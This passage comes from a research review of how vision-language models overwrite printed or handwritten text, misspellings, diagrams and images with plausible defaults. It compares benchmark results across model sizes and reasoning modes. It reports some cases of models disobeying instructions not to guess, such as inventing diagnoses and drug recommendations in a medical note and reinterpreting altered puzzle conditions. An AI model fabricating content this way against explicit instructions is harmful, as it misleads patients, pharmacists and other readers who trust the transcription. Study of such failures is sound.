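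Even a user who asks for corrections may get too many. Kai and colleagues included paragraphs with no errors in their proofreading test, so any edit to them was unnecessary. With a plain prompt, the four large models made between 0.33 and 0.46 edits per 100 characters, or roughly two in a paragraph of average length for the test (about 466 characters). The stated reason was often that the new wording was "more formal" or "more standard". When DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the language first and checked the facts in a second stage, its rate rose to 1.15.

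These figures include one comparison between models of different sizes in the same family. On error-free text, Qwen3-235B made 0.34 edits per 100 characters and Qwen3-4B made 0.23. On paragraphs that contained both language and factual errors, and needed 0.72 edits per 100 characters, the larger model made 0.54 and the smaller one 0.24. The smaller model edited correct and incorrect text at almost the same rate. The larger one made more unnecessary changes, but it distinguished better between paragraphs that needed changing and those that didn't.

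### Showing the correction

The strongest objection to overwriting applies even when the correction is accurate. A silent correction hides the model's choice, so the reader can't tell which words came from the page and has no reason to check them. If a model changes "methotrexate 10 mg daily" to "methotrexate 10 mg weekly", the prescription looks ordinary and the pharmacist won't phone the doctor. If the doctor really believes that arthritis patients should take the drug every day, the next patient will also be prescribed a daily dose.

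A model could instead return the note as written, add that the drug is probably methotrexate, and warn that daily use is unusual for arthritis. That would meet all three standards. Editors do something similar when they print a misspelling and add "sic" or a footnote.

For typed text, this already works fairly well. The systems in *CLFEC* list each original passage beside its correction, with a reason, so a user can reject an edit. In one version, the model works as an agent that plans its edits and makes them one at a time, and a program also rejects any edit whose quoted passage doesn't occur exactly once in the source. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.39 edits per 100 characters of error-free text in this version, and 1.09 when it searched for evidence and corrected everything in a single pass. Kai and colleagues credit the planning step, which makes the model list its intended changes first.

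Photographs and scans are harder, because a program has no exact text to compare the output with. If a model never identified the printed form, it has no second version to return. Models are also poor at signalling doubt. The prompt for the Uruguayan documents provided a marker for unreadable text, but most models invented plausible words where nothing was legible. Models have trouble reporting two answers even when the input is typed. In the task from *Task Matters* that combined memory with a plausible contradictory passage, each of the five open models selected exactly the two expected answers at most 2.1% of the time.

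A separate OCR program could supply the literal version. *When Low CER is Not Enough* suggests combining the two kinds of system because they seem to fail in different places. But DocTR gets about a quarter of the words on a typical page wrong, so flagging every disagreement would make the few that matter hard to find. Checking only names, dates and numbers would be more practical, since mistakes in those do the most damage.

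Flags also take time to read, and a corrected shopping list doesn't need one. Silent correction is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and the user would soon notice it. For prescriptions, students' work and archives, it is safer to keep the literal text by default and show any correction beside it.

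## Do stronger models make more prior-driven errors, or only a larger share of them?

An error is prior-driven if the wrong output is more probable than the correct one. Prior-driven errors can become rarer even as they make up a larger share of a model's errors. Suppose two models transcribe the same pages.

| Invented model | All errors | Prior-driven | Other | Prior-driven share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
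| Weaker | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Better | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |

The better model makes barely half as many prior-driven errors. They make up a larger share of its errors only because its other errors fell by an even larger proportion. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the better model overwrites its input more often.

The share still gives some idea of how hard the remaining errors are to find. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) compares two one-letter errors, "strategicallv" for "strategically" and ACFD for AGFD, an agency's acronym. A reader can fix the first immediately but has no reason to question the second. In the invented example, a spelling checker might catch all the "other" errors and miss all the prior-driven ones. The better model would still leave fewer hidden errors, 32 instead of 60, but its pages would have only 8 obvious mistakes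 from which a reader could tell that something was wrong.

### Errors in handwriting

The main evidence on what share of errors is prior-driven comes from *WILDHANDBENCH* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents, such as letters, medical records and class notes. Two-thirds of the documents are in Simplified Chinese, and most of the rest are in English. The team also had people transcribe the same images in a single pass, without help.

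They calculate the prior-driven share in four steps:

1. Align the output with the correct transcription and keep only the segments that differ.
2. Use a separate language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to measure the perplexity of both versions of each segment. Perplexity is how unpredictable a language model finds a piece of text, so more probable text has lower perplexity.
3. Count a segment as prior-driven if the output has lower perplexity than the truth. Text inserted where the page has nothing always counts.
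4. Divide the total length of the prior-driven segments by the total length of all the wrong segments.

As a formula, where mᵢ is the output's version of segment i and gᵢ is the correct version:

prior-driven share = Σ |mᵢ| × [1 if ppl(mᵢ) < ppl(gᵢ), otherwise 0] / Σ |mᵢ|

The lengths |mᵢ| are measured in the output, so one long invented sentence outweighs many single-character errors, and omitted text has no weight. The denominator includes only errors, whereas Cheng and colleagues report their Literal, Canonical and Other rates as percentages of all images.

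The table shows results for seven of the models and for people. Both columns average the results for running text, tables and formulas.

| Reader | Overall score | Prior-driven share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.3 | 79.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 54.2 | 64.5 |
| GLM-OCR | 54.1 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | 9.5 | 90.8 |
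| People | 77.1 | 49.3 |

Zhang and colleagues find no simple relation between share and accuracy. The two Gemini models have the highest scores and also high shares, but Kimi-K3 is almost as accurate as Gemini 3.5 Flash and its share is seven points lower. DeepSeek-OCR2, the weakest of the 18 models, has the highest share. A model that can barely read the page relies mostly on its knowledge of language, so most of what it writes is plausible invention. The share can also be high for a model that reads well, because it makes few visual errors and most of its remaining errors are plausible ones.

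Model type seems to matter somewhat. The seven general models average 76%, compared with 70% for the OCR specialists, excluding DeepSeek-OCR2.

Prior-driven errors can be serious. In one medical note, the doctor had diagnosed acute mesenteric lymphadenitis (inflamed lymph nodes in the abdomen), acute enteritis and terminal ileitis. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only the third diagnosis right and replaced the others with diverticulitis and colon polyps. It also added a recommendation to remove the polyps and named two drugs where the doctor had written only to continue oral medication. It did this despite instructions not to guess or infer. The human reader couldn't make out the first two diagnoses and wrote question marks.

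In that case the model filled in text that a person couldn't read either. But Gemini also invented text when transcribing a trainee's report on bathing and caring for babies, which the human reader transcribed perfectly. Gemini's version described training in first aid for choking babies. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 garbled many characters on the same page but kept the subject. The team chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

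### From shares to counts

For running text, multiplying the edit distance per 100 characters by the prior-driven share gives a rough count of prior-driven errors. The last column below shows this product, which does not appear in the paper.

| Reader | Text edit distance | Prior-driven share, text (%) | Prior-driven errors per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 26.1 | 65.3 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.3 | 71.2 | 17 |
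| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.1 | 71.4 | 19 |
| People | 30.1 | 67.0 | 20 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 41.5 | 52.6 | 22 |
| GLM-OCR | 54.2 | 57.0 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | 91.7 | 84.1 | 77 |

The models that transcribed text best also made the fewest prior-driven errors. Much as with the two invented models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about a fifth fewer prior-driven errors than PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 but almost two-thirds fewer errors of other kinds, so a larger share of its errors were prior-driven.

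These counts are approximate, mainly because the two measures treat omissions differently. If a model skips half a page, its edit distance rises to about 50, but its prior-driven share doesn't change, because the missing text has no length in the output. Multiplying the two figures then counts most of the missing half as prior-driven. Multiplying the two averages also generally gives a different result from multiplying the figures for each page and then averaging.

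The broad ranking, however, doesn't depend much on the shares. Across the 18 models, edit distance ranges from 24 to 92, while the text share ranges only from 53% to 84%, so the number of prior-driven errors depends largely on the total number of errors. Even if all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's text errors were prior-driven, it would have about 24 per 100 characters, fewer than GLM-OCR but slightly more than PaddleOCR.

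A score on this benchmark is an imperfect measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored poorly on text but ranked third of the 18 models on formulas. It may be particularly weak at reading Chinese handwriting. On *Ancient-Bench* (2026), which tests reading text on ancient Chinese artifacts, its predecessor Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.1, compared with 48.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Comparing two sizes of the same model avoids some of these problems. In the Arabic books used for *Reading or Guessing?*, Qwen3-VL 2B misread 10,768 words and the 8B model misread 7,585. Misreadings that were real words fell by 13%, from about 4,340 to 3,785, while those that weren't fell by 41%, so the real-word share rose from 40.3% to 49.9%. Greek shows the same pattern, with real-word misreadings falling only slightly, from about 316 to 295. A real word isn't always more probable than the word it replaces,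 so the real-word share is related to the prior-driven share but not equivalent to it.

Total errors can also fall while silent corrections increase. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compares two models fine-tuned on eighteenth-century print. Qwen2.5-VL 7B got 0.60% of characters wrong, compared with 1.05% for TrOCR, a much smaller model built for transcription, but Qwen was more likely to regularise old spellings. The models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison can't show that capability was responsible.

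Most words in ordinary handwriting are the ones a language model would expect, so a stronger prior usually helps. A model could therefore make fewer prior-driven errors per page and still be worse at reading unusual words. One page in the handwriting collection is a copy of a famous poem by Su Shi in which the writer reversed two characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the standard order, while the human reader kept the reversal. Such cases are too rare on ordinary pages to affect the count much, so the falling totals don't show whether stronger models do better or worse when the text isn't what they expect.

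### The comparison with people

Prior-driven errors made up 67% of people's errors on text, 34% on tables and 46% on formulas, an average of 49%. Zhang and colleagues compare that average with the models' shares of 63% to 91% and conclude that people and models make different kinds of error. On running text, however, eight of the 18 models had a lower share than people did.

The gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro is 28 percentage points. Text contributes just over one point, tables about 11 and formulas about 16. The formula results are the least reliable, because the metric classes 88% to 98% of every model's formula errors as prior-driven. The team thinks this is probably because LaTeX, the code for the formulas, is highly predictable, so even a legitimate difference in notation can have lower perplexity than the reference. People had to write LaTeX too, but their code may be less regular.

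The metric also handles question marks badly. When a person writes "????" for an illegible phrase, the metric compares the perplexity of the question marks with that of the missing words. If the question marks are more predictable, it counts this admission of uncertainty as a prior-driven error. The human share for text may therefore overstate how much people guessed. Question marks also raise the edit distance, which may help explain why three models beat people on text. In the medical note, writing question marks is obviously different from inventing a diagnosis, but neither score captures that difference well.

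### What makes an error prior-driven?

Like the categories in SceneFaith, the metric doesn't identify an error's cause or estimate how often a visual slip would produce a more common character by chance. Nguyen and Zang do compare errors with chance, in the output of seven systems across 16 languages. In the languages where they could count real words, wrong letters from general vision-language models formed real words far more often than chance would predict, while those from a traditional OCR system did so at close to the chance rate. The comparison doesn't show whether this excess of plausible errors grows as models improve.

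The result also depends on the judge, Qwen3-8B-Base. A different language model would classify some borderline errors differently, and this one comes from the same family as two of the tested models. The transcriptions used as correct answers could also be biased, because the annotators saw suggestions from three models. If they sometimes accepted a plausible but wrong guess for an ambiguous word, a model that made the same guess would be marked correct. A second annotator checked every page, which reduces this risk. The researchers work at Baidu, which makes PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, so it would help if another team repeated the measurement.

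### Leaving a gap

A model that can't read a word may also leave it out. Suppose the better of the two invented models left blanks instead of making 20 of its 32 prior-driven errors. It would still fail to transcribe 40 items, but only 12 of its 20 remaining wrong outputs would be prior-driven, so the prior-driven share would fall back to 60%.

*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) tested whether models leave such gaps. Volunteers walked backwards while filming objects with text on them, so the text shrank until it was hard or impossible to read. The clear opening frame provided the correct transcription for the later ones. The researchers told the models to output nothing if no text was legible.

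On frames with text no more than 20 pixels high, OpenAI's GPT-5 returned nothing 14.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 7.4% and Kimi K2.6 6.5%. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, repeated text in a loop on 14.3% of these frames. In the remaining outputs, 6.3% of GPT-5's words were not in the correct transcription, compared with 26.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's. These last two figures include both misread and invented words.

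GPT-5 had two advantages in this comparison. It drafted the transcriptions used as the correct answers, and human reviewers changed only a fifth of the video transcriptions. Its score also leaves out the frames for which it returned nothing, which were probably among the hardest.

The results also don't show that stronger models leave more gaps. GPT-6 Astra returned a blank about half as often as GPT-5. A blank is the right response only when the text is illegible, and GPT-6 Astra may have been able to read more of the frames. In a separate test with clean text four pixels high, it got 27% of characters right and GPT-5 got 11%.

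Returning nothing for a whole frame may also be easier than marking one illegible word on an otherwise readable page. The models in *When Low CER is Not Enough* that guessed instead of marking unreadable text could run on the researchers' own computers, so GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra might do better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading closed model, also guessed in the medical note.

Training can encourage guessing. Tang and Shin trained a model, also called Hawkeye, to match the transcription of the clear frame even when the frame it saw was blurred. They acknowledge that this could reward guesses about text that was no longer visible. Training raised the share of words that the 8-billion-parameter version transcribed correctly across the test videos from 61% to 70%. On small text, the share of its words that weren't in the correct transcription rose from 21.4% to 24.7%, a difference that could be due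 to chance.

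## Does overwriting rise with size and reasoning within one model family?

A ranking of models from different makers can't show whether size causes overwriting, because the models also differ in training data, image encoder and much else. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on ordinary images and on images altered so that something has an unusual number of parts. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, scored 47.5% on the altered images, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). *CounterCount* suggests that scale alone does not remove the bias, but this relies on the assumption that the closed models are larger. Even if they are, other differences between the companies' methods could explain the gap.

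Models released under one family name usually share an architecture and a training recipe, so comparing them removes many of these differences. Saxena and colleagues point out that models in a family may still differ in image encoder, training data, later training and image processing. Some large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture-of-experts. Qwen3-VL 235B uses about 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 32B model, which uses all of its parameters.

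Small reversals are also fairly common. In Saxena and colleagues' comparisons across four families and eight general benchmarks, the larger model was ahead in 74.8% of cases, and the smaller one was ahead by at least five questions in 3.6%. Where reversals occurred, accuracy usually went up and down across the sizes rather than falling steadily. A trend across three sizes may therefore be an accident of the particular models, and it is stronger evidence if it recurs on other tasks.

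### Misspelt signs

SceneFaith gives the most direct evidence from within one model family. It uses 781 images of misspelt words. Cheng and colleagues rejected images if the usual spelling appeared anywhere else in the image or if the misspelt word was unreadable in a close crop.

Six of the 15 models tested were versions of Qwen3-VL, with an Instruct and a Thinking model in each of three sizes. The table shows the percentage of Literal answers (the printed text), Canonical answers (the usual spelling) and Other answers. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows the share of each model's errors that were Canonical.

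| Qwen3-VL model | Literal | Canonical | Other | Canonical share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 62.23 | 19.46 | 18.31 | 51.5 |
| 32B Instruct | 60.95 | 27.53 | 11.52 | 70.5 |
| 235B Instruct | 61.20 | 32.39 | 6.40 | 83.5 |
| 8B Thinking | 48.53 | 37.90 | 13.57 | 73.6 |
| 32B Thinking | 47.50 | 44.43 | 8.07 | 84.6 |
| 235B Thinking | 62.36 | 32.27 | 5.38 | 85.7 |

In the Instruct series, the rewriting rate rises with size from 19.46% to 32.39%, while literal accuracy stays near 61%. Canonical answers rise by about 13 percentage points, and Other answers, which are mostly near misses in spelling, fall by about 12. In the handwriting results, prior-driven errors were a larger share of the better models' errors, but there were fewer of them. Here the number of prior-driven errors rises too, from 152 signs to 253.

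This is the clearest recent support for the view that more capable models overwrite more. Someone who needs the exact text gains nothing from the larger model and gets errors that are harder to notice. But the 8B model garbled many of the words it didn't correct, so its low rewriting rate doesn't mean it copies more faithfully. One plausible explanation is that all three models fail to make out about the same number of signs, and the larger ones are better at guessing the wording of an ordinary sign. The totals can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the 235B model corrected the same signs that the 8B model garbled.

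The trend also appears when the text is moderately blurred, with rewriting rates of 26.76%, 33.80% and 41.74%. On the separate set of 150 paired scenes, the rates were 8.00%, 12.67% and 16.67% where the scene suggested the usual word, and literal accuracy fell from 88.00% to 79.33%. When a plain grey background replaced the scene around the same patches of text, however, the rates were 25.33%, 6.00% and 36.67%. The 8B and 235B models rewrote far more on the grey background than in scenes that favoured the correction, so the image's appearance can evidently matter more than the model's size.

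The order of the models also depends on how size is measured. By the number of parameters in use at a time, the 235B Instruct model falls between the 8B and 32B models, and the rewriting rate rises from 19.46% to 32.39%, then drops to 27.53%. The Thinking series has no steady trend either, and its largest model rewrites least. The 8B and 32B Instruct models give the simplest comparison of size because both use all their parameters, and the 32B model's rate is about eight points higher.

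### Other makers and newer versions

The table below lists the remaining nine models, which don't form a series of sizes. The last column gives the Canonical rate when the text was moderately blurred.

| Model | Literal | Canonical | Other | Canonical, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.14 | 8.45 | 1.41 | 20.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.76 | 8.96 | 1.28 | 18.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.35 | 11.01 | 0.64 | 19.97 |
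| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.02 | 12.16 | 2.82 | 22.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.10 | 19.46 | 2.43 | 40.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.35 | 29.58 | 3.07 | 45.33 |
| GLM-4.6V | 74.26 | 21.25 | 4.48 | 32.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.43 | 31.88 | 2.69 | 49.68 |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.27 | 58.51 | 9.22 | 60.51 |

OpenAI's models show the opposite trend to the Qwen Instruct series. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the rewriting rate fell from 29.58% to 19.46% and literal accuracy rose by almost 11 points. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these successive versions, so the comparison can't show whether size affects overwriting. It does suggest that a developer can improve a model and reduce overwriting at the same time. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, though. In the paired scenes that suggested the usual word, the two models were almost level, at 17.33% and 16.00%. GPT-5.5 also helped check the quality of the images,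 and those checks might have removed some images that it found hard to read.

The six closed models, listed first in the table, had an average rewriting rate of 14.94%, compared with 33.96% for the nine open models. Their literal accuracy was 83.12%, compared with 57.19%. If capability caused overwriting, the closed models would probably have rewritten more than the open ones. But six of the nine open models are versions of Qwen3-VL, and the two groups overlap: the open GLM-4.6V rewrote less than the closed GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from Google's cheapest range, had the lowest rate of all, so price and presumed size are also poor guides to how much a model rewrites.

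Models also tend to share these errors. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the same answer for 474 images. Of those answers, 18 were wrong, and 16 of the 18 were the usual spelling. When Cheng and colleagues required Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking to agree as well, they lost 165 correct answers and removed none of the 18 errors.

### Changing what the model sees

Four models also read the signs under several other conditions. The table shows their rewriting rates, in percent.

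| Image | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 29.58 | 8.96 | 12.16 | 44.43 |
| Full scene, text blurred | 45.33 | 18.44 | 22.66 | 51.47 |
| Scene painted grey | 11.01 | 2.43 | 2.56 | 24.33 |
| Scene painted grey, text blurred | 20.87 | 10.76 | 11.40 | 25.61 |
| Close crop of the text | 5.63 | 2.18 | 3.59 | 7.55 |

Blurring raised the overwriting rates of GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude by eight to ten points even when no scene suggested a word. The letters still legible must have been enough to prompt the usual spelling, unless the blur made similar letters look the same.

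Cropping helped Qwen most. Its literal accuracy rose from 47.50% on the full image to 67.86% with the scene painted grey and 86.94% on the crop. Both changes remove the scene, but the crop also fills the frame with the text and enlarges it where necessary. Cropping therefore prevented most of Qwen's rewriting without changing its weights, and is worth trying first when transcribing signs with such a model. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on only one size of Qwen, so it isn't known whether the gap between the 8B and 235B Instruct models would remain after cropping.

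### Reversed arrows

Software engineers use UML diagrams to show the classes in a program (roughly, kinds of object) and the relations between them. An arrow from Dog to Animal, for example, means that Dog inherits from Animal. In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) reversed such arrows without changing the names or layout, then asked models whether the usual relation still held. The prompt explained the notation and told the models to ignore what they knew about the names. The table shows accuracy on reversed diagrams with two classes.

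| Family | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B or 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 21.74 | 32.23 | 76.14 | 80.29 |
| InternVL3.5 | 39.06 | 1.66 | 15.00 | 18.79 |

A model may fail because it can't read arrows, so these figures alone can't settle whether overwriting rises with size, though they suggest that size helps in one family and harms in the other. The team therefore ran two checks. They asked the models to list the class names, and to read the arrows with the names replaced by initials, which give a model little basis for expectations. To pass, a model had to list the names correctly at least 95% of the time and get at least half of the arrows between initials right.

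Most of the InternVL3.5 models failed at least one check. The 2B model failed both, and with initials the 4B and 8B models got only 12.40% and 49.23% of the arrows right. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo conclude that the family's apparent inverse scaling comes largely from a lack of skill. Qwen3's 2B model also failed, so part of that family's improvement must come from learning to read the diagrams.

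InternVL3.5 38B passed both checks and still got fewer than one in five reversed diagrams right. That looks like real overwriting by a large model, although reading half of the arrows correctly is a low standard for being able to read them. Across the four open models that passed, accuracy was 32.94 points lower on reversed diagrams than on ordinary ones. Enlarging the images barely changed the gap across the open models, so small print is unlikely to be the cause.

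The trend in Qwen3 also depends on the diagram. When the team added a third class and reversed both relations, the 32B model's accuracy fell to 32.24%, below the 8B model (44.01%) and even the 2B model (35.08%). Busier diagrams are harder to read, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the 32B model relied more on its expectations. OpenAI's models did better. GPT-5.4 scored about 91% on two-class diagrams whichever way the arrow pointed, and 86.05% with three classes. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 97.95% on ordinary diagrams to 87.95% on reversed ones and 65.41% with three classes.

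### Six-fingered hands

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 300 ordinary images with altered ones that defy common sense, such as a hand with six fingers or a whale in a small fish tank. Each multiple-choice question offers the right answer, the common-sense answer and two others. The paper reports common-sense answers as a share of errors. The table converts these figures to percentages of all altered images to show how often each Qwen3-VL model gave the common-sense answer.

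| Size | Instruct, correct | Instruct, common-sense | Thinking, correct | Thinking, common-sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 32.0 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 40.0 |
| 4B | 34.3 | 55.7 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| 8B | 42.0 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 44.7 |
| 32B | 46.0 | 45.7 | 60.5 | 32.8 |

In the Instruct series, correct answers increase with size. Common-sense answers become slightly less common overall between 2B and 32B, but they rise from 74% to 85% of the errors, which would make the largest model seem the most inclined to overwrite if only its errors were counted. The 8B and 32B models each give 137 common-sense answers out of 300, so the gain in accuracy between them comes entirely from fewer mistakes of other kinds. The Thinking models improve clearly only at 32B.

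Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably eliminate the problem, and their results for GPT-5.4 support this. On yes-or-no questions about the altered images, GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-5.4 Mini (63.67% and 64.00%), and on multiple choice it scored only somewhat better (58.86% and 53.33%). The advantage in resisting expectations about arrows in the diagrams evidently doesn't carry over to the fingers and whales in these images.

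### Models trained to reason

Training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers can also make it more capable, and in SceneFaith this affected overwriting more than size did. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL rewrote signs at a rate 18.44 points higher than the Instruct version at 8B and 16.90 points higher at 32B. At 8B, the Thinking model gave the usual spelling for 136 signs that the Instruct model had copied correctly, and the reverse happened for only 16. At 235B, the counts were 49 and 54, so the difference disappeared.

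Cheng and colleagues suggest that the 235B model's mixture-of-experts design might explain the exception, but they had no other mixture-of-experts model in Qwen3-VL to compare it with. They also caution that the Thinking and Instruct versions are separate models. Because the two were trained differently, the extra rewriting at 8B and 32B could come from training rather than from the reasoning before a particular answer.

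The written reasoning shows little sign of deliberate correction. The three Thinking models gave 895 Canonical answers in total, and the reasoning for only seven of them contained both the printed string and the usual spelling. Cases like the change from "uher" to "usher" are therefore rare, although a search for exact strings would miss a word the model spelled out letter by letter. In another case, the 32B model noted that "mont-evideo" was probably a typing error and copied it anyway.

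In contrast, *CDH-Bench* found that the Thinking models gave more correct answers than the Instruct models at every size, and fewer common-sense ones. The task may suit reasoning better, since a model can go through the fingers of a hand one by one, while reading a short word on a sign involves fewer steps. The questions may also help, because some ask what is unusual about the image, so the model may already expect something odd.

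Reasoning can also make a model rely less on the image. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) measures how often vision-language models revise an answer based on the image when they reconsider it. Thinking models did so 35.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for the matching Instruct models. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the rates were 31.8% and 60.0%. The paper suggests that the reasoning a model has already written competes with the image. In all five families or series that the paper compares by size, larger models made image-based revisions more often, so size and reasoning had opposite effects.

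Models don't always reason when their reasoning mode is on. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models with the mode on still wrote nothing of substance before transcribing a page, and the fidelity of their transcriptions barely changed.

### Longer reasoning in the same model

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* isolated the effect of reasoning by rerunning the prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and varying how long each model reasoned. On Resisting Correction, the copying task, all three models improved as they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse once it began to reason, and more reasoning made no further difference.

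The same paper tested models on simple questions worded like famous puzzles. One describes the birthday paradox, in which two people in a room are likely to share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on such questions as their reasoning grew longer. They often began by naming the famous problem and then applied its solution. Adding irrelevant puzzles to the prompt tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

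*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of error more broadly, with 84 competition maths problems and 80 logic puzzles altered so that the usual solution no longer worked. Four of the models could run with reasoning on or off. The table shows how often these four answered correctly, counting only responses that, according to a judging model, showed an understanding of the altered condition. The maths results are only for problems from AIME, an American competition.

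| Model | AIME, reasoning off | AIME, reasoning on | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 45.14 | 33.25 | 74.30 | 38.28 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.17 | 24.10 | 74.16 | 38.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.64 | 50.45 | 70.09 | 69.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.80 | 57.00 | 79.97 | 65.88 |

Reasoning lowered every score, but the loss on puzzles was severe only for the two Qwen models. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B noticed the altered condition of the puzzles 96% of the time, compared with 84% with it off, yet it got the answer wrong far more often. In one example, a model told that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile, which restored the familiar puzzle about breeding rabbits. In another, a model told that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi decided that this must be a typing error.

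Size made no difference to the Qwen3 models' performance with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the larger model did worse on the altered AIME problems, although the margins of error are about six points either way.

When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3 32B after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.25% to 53.66%, but its score on the originals fell from 75.42% to 31.09%, so cutting the reasoning short is not a general remedy. Instructing the model to follow the problem as written raised its score on the altered problems less, to between 38% and 45% depending on the wording, but did little harm on the originals. The puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so a few well-known ones could account for much of the effect, and none of these tasks involves transcription.

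### How the results might fit together

No study has tested an explanation that covers all of these results, so this one is an inference. The studies disagree about size partly because they compared different sizes. The tests with diagrams and altered images show large gains from size mainly because they include models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, some of which lack basic skills. All three tests of Qwen cover the range from 8B to 32B, where there is much less evidence that size helps. The 32B Instruct model corrected more signs than the 8B one, accuracy on reversed arrows rose by 4 points with two classes and fell by 12 with three, and the number of common-sense answers about altered images stayed the same.

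The question put to the model probably matters too. The questions about diagrams and altered images point to the disputed detail, whereas SceneFaith's prompt gives no hint that the spelling may be wrong. If larger models differ from small ones more in ability than in default behaviour, such a hint should help them more. The worked examples that Wang and colleagues gave to Qwen3-VL did help the larger models more. On animals in the wrong colour, 16 examples raised accuracy by 0.3 points at 4B, 6.7 at 8B, 15.3 at 32B and 18.9 at 235B.

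Reasoning may help when a model can go back to the evidence and hurt when it works from a first impression. A model can reread a misspelling in a typed prompt, because the exact tokens are still there, and it can count fingers again. But it may correct a misspelt sign when it first writes down what the sign says, and then reason from the wrong word. This would explain why reasoning helped with Resisting Correction and harmed the smaller Qwen models on SceneFaith. It doesn't explain why Qwen3-VL 235B was unaffected, or why Claude Sonnet 4 got worse at Memo Trap, where the instruction was also available as text.

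Researchers could test most of this in one experiment, using a family whose models all use all of their parameters. They would run each size on SceneFaith with reasoning on and off, both with and without a warning that some words are misspelt. If the explanation is right, the warning should reduce rewriting most in the largest models. If those models still rewrote more than the small ones after the warning, the case that size itself increases overwriting would be much stronger.

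## Do models misread the input, or read it and override it?

A warning about misspellings can only help a model that can detect them. Misreading should become rarer as image encoders improve, but overriding could become more common as models learn more about language.

Misreading the input and overriding it can produce the same output, so the most informative experiments examine or change a model's internals. These experiments give fairly good evidence that models override the input when counting legs or naming colours, but much weaker evidence that they do so when transcribing misspelt words.

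### Scrambled words on a clean page

To test transcription without blur or awkward lettering, the team behind *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* built a benchmark called FaithC4. It has 1,455 single pages of web text (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean), rendered in a small but clear font. The team altered about 5% of the characters on each page in one of three ways:

- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
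- Visual substitution replaces letters with similar-looking ones, as in "stsndord".
- Random substitution replaces every letter, as in "xkpmewqi".

Chinese has no scrambled version, because it doesn't put spaces between words. Some of the visual substitutions, such as "rn" for "m", are not fair tests of reading because they are almost impossible to see at normal size.

The team tested 15 systems and measured how much altering the pages raised the word error rate. In English, the rise was at most 0.72 percentage points for two traditional OCR systems, 0.10 to 3.42 points for five OCR-specialised models, and 0.59 to 3.44 points for most general models. Two general models fell outside that range. InternVL3.5 4B's error rate rose by 6.90 points on scrambled pages, while Gemini 3 Flash's never rose by more than 0.23 points, similar to the traditional systems.

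The table shows the percentage of English words that ten of the systems got wrong. The fifth column gives the share of errors on scrambled words where the model wrote the original word. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the product of the two columns before it and estimates the percentage of all scrambled words that the model restored.

| System | All words, clean page | Untouched words, scrambled page | Scrambled words | Restored, share of errors | Restored, share of scrambled words |
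|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0 |
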